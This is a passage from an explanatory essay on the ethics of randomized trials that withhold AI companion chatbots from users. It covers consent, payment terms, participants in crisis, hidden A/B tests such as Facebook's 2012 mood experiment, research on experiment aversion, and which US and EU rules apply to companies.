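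The conditions of payment may matter more than the amount. If Ana loses her payment when she opens the assistant, then on a terrible night she has to choose between the money and the help she is used to. The Declaration gives participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal, but if a large bonus is paid on the last day, anyone who withdraws early loses it. Researchers can pay for each day completed, pay for surveys whether or not people abstained, and let anyone resume use for safety reasons without losing money. More people will probably lapse under these terms, which will shrink the intention-to-treat effect, but the comparison between groups stays valid.

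Under the Declaration, researchers may study particularly vulnerable people if the research responds to their needs, they stand to benefit from it, and either it can't be done in a less vulnerable group or leaving them out would worsen existing disparities. A trial with dependent users could meet these conditions, because studying light users can't show how stopping affects somebody who confides in a chatbot every night. Researchers should still exclude people for whom the assistant is the main protection against suicidal thoughts, and people who need it because of a disability, such as a blind man who uses it to read his letters.

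When a participant depends on a relationship, someone outside it should be involved in obtaining consent. The Association wrote this rule with doctors and patients in mind, but it applies well to companion chatbots. An invitation to join a study shouldn't come from a companion the user feels loyal to.

A gradual reduction may be safer than a sudden stop. Researchers should check on participants' mood every few days, arrange other support in advance and restore access for anyone who gets much worse. They should keep following these people and analyze them in their assigned group. Everyone who wants the assistant back after the trial should get it. Researchers should warn participants beforehand if the developer might change or retire the model during the trial.

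### People in crisis

Giving a suicidal person an untested chatbot may be as dangerous as withholding one. The safest comparison gives every participant proven crisis care and randomly assigns half of them to receive the assistant as well. Leaving a control group without any care would violate the Declaration of Helsinki's rule on serious or irreversible harm. Researchers also shouldn't randomly cut off someone in crisis from an AI companion they already rely on.

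Heinz and colleagues excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. This protected the people most at risk, but it meant the trial provided little evidence about them. The 2024 Declaration requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion, so excluding people isn't automatically the cautious choice. Researchers could reasonably begin with people at lower risk and include those at higher risk only when safeguards have worked.

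According to CrisisTalk, Therabot had three safeguards for dangerous conversations. The chatbot attempted crisis intervention, an alert button connected the user to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of staff called or texted. A trial with people in crisis should offer the alert button and staff contact to the control group as well. This might make the assistant look less useful, because good human support helps both groups, but the trial would measure the practical effect of adding the assistant to proper care.

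Consent is difficult because someone in acute distress may not be able to weigh a complicated choice. Researchers can ask people for consent while they are well and check later that they still agree. An independent committee should review every suicide attempt or hospital admission promptly instead of waiting for a statistically significant difference, which a trial of ordinary size would almost never detect. People who responded well to the assistant shouldn't lose access to it when the trial ends unless other support is in place.

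### Withholding a feature without telling users

Software companies routinely withhold features from randomly chosen users, usually without asking them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in such tests on social media rarely know about them and that the risk is usually minimal. Few people would insist that a company get their consent before testing the color of a button.

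Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes the best-known controversy, a Facebook experiment on users' moods. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of some 700,000 users so that some saw relatively more positive language and others more negative. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported in 2014 that people's own posts shifted in the same direction by at most about 0.02 standard deviations, so the harm to a typical user was probably tiny. The stronger objection is that Facebook tried to make some people's feeds gloomier without their knowledge and had no way to look after anyone who reacted badly. A developer that secretly tested a colder or more flattering chatbot would deserve the same criticism.

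Cornell's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook ran the experiment and the university's researchers saw only the results. Ethics boards still use similar reasoning. The University of Texas at Austin's board approved an experiment on vaccine advertisements, reported in *Behavioral nudges in social media ads*, without requiring users' consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals.

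A company that wants to measure well-being could ask users to join a standing panel. Members would agree to occasional hidden tests that withhold a feature from some of them, and the company would explain each test afterwards. The company should leave out children and anyone whose messages suggest a crisis, compare complaints and severe events between groups, and stop if the group without the feature does clearly worse. Once it decides the feature helps, it should promptly give it to that group. It shouldn't test a safety feature it already believes works, such as a referral to a crisis line, by secretly switching it off for some users.

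### Why people dislike experiments

Many people are more comfortable with an untested policy for everyone than with a randomized comparison. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the director's decision at 3.93 if all doctors got the reminder on their badges, 4.35 if it went on posters, and 2.74 if the director ran a randomized comparison of the two.

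In four experiments, people objected inconsistently to missing consent. Of those who read about a randomized comparison, 18% complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone, although nobody had asked the patients in either case. Similarly, if OpenAI launched a memory feature to all its users at once, it would not have their consent to an experiment either, and it would learn less about the feature's effects than it would from a randomized comparison.

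Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*, which is that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of its options. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, an experiment comparing a dairy dessert with a peanut dessert will upset 60%, even though each dessert alone upsets only 30%. They re-analyzed seven of the scenarios by estimating how each person would rate the option they liked less. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked options, so there was no sign that people disliked the experiments more. The seven didn't include the hospital scenario, but they argued that it was misleading because only the experiment made the director appear to withhold a life-saving reminder.

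Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, replied that some people object to an experiment even when they approve of both options. Later researchers replicated the original result but didn't find it consistently when they changed the scenarios. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that those researchers changed many things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered. People seem to be averse to experiments in some situations, particularly medical ones, but not in general.

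Public discomfort with experiments can influence what organizations do. In *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian government agencies reported that large rollouts of programs with uncertain effects were easier than gradual ones that would allow evaluation. A company that fears headlines about "experimenting on users" has the same incentive to launch without measuring the effects. Organizations should respond to this discomfort by explaining the trial and asking for consent rather than skipping the trial.

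### Which laws apply to companies

Whether a company needs an ethics committee depends mostly on who pays for the research and whether the product is a medical device:

| Rules | How they apply to a company that tests its own assistant |
|---|---|
| US Common Rule (ethics review and consent) | Only if a federal agency conducts or funds the research, or the company has agreed to follow the rule |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules | Whoever pays, if the trial tests a medical device |
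| US consumer law | Bans unfair or deceptive conduct but doesn't require ethics review |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Requires a legal basis for using personal data, and usually explicit consent or a research exemption for health data, but no ethics committee |
| EU medical device law | Requires ethics review and informed consent for clinical investigations of devices |
| EU AI Act | Bans seriously harmful manipulation and requires consent for real-world tests of some high-risk systems |

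In much of the United States, a developer could therefore fund a study that secretly withholds a general-purpose assistant from some users for six months and surveys users about loneliness, without any outside ethics review. Some states have stricter rules. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to research on people regardless of who funds it. Universities also usually require review when their own staff take part, but the Facebook and vaccine studies show that dividing the work can limit what a board examines. Even under the Common Rule, a board can waive consent for minimal-risk research if the study would otherwise be impracticable and meets certain other conditions.

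In the EU, a company would find it harder to collect the loneliness data without telling users, especially if the answers revealed something about their mental health. But users who agree to data processing haven't necessarily agreed to go without a potentially helpful tool, and a privacy notice could meet the data requirement without mentioning that the tool would be withheld.

An app that claims to treat depression may count as a medical device, while a general assistant that people use for the same purpose usually doesn't. The stricter rules for medical devices can therefore fail to cover the product that far more distressed people use. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental-health devices based on generative AI in November 2025, but as of October 2026 neither US nor EU regulators appear to have issued binding guidance on trials that withhold a general-purpose chatbot.
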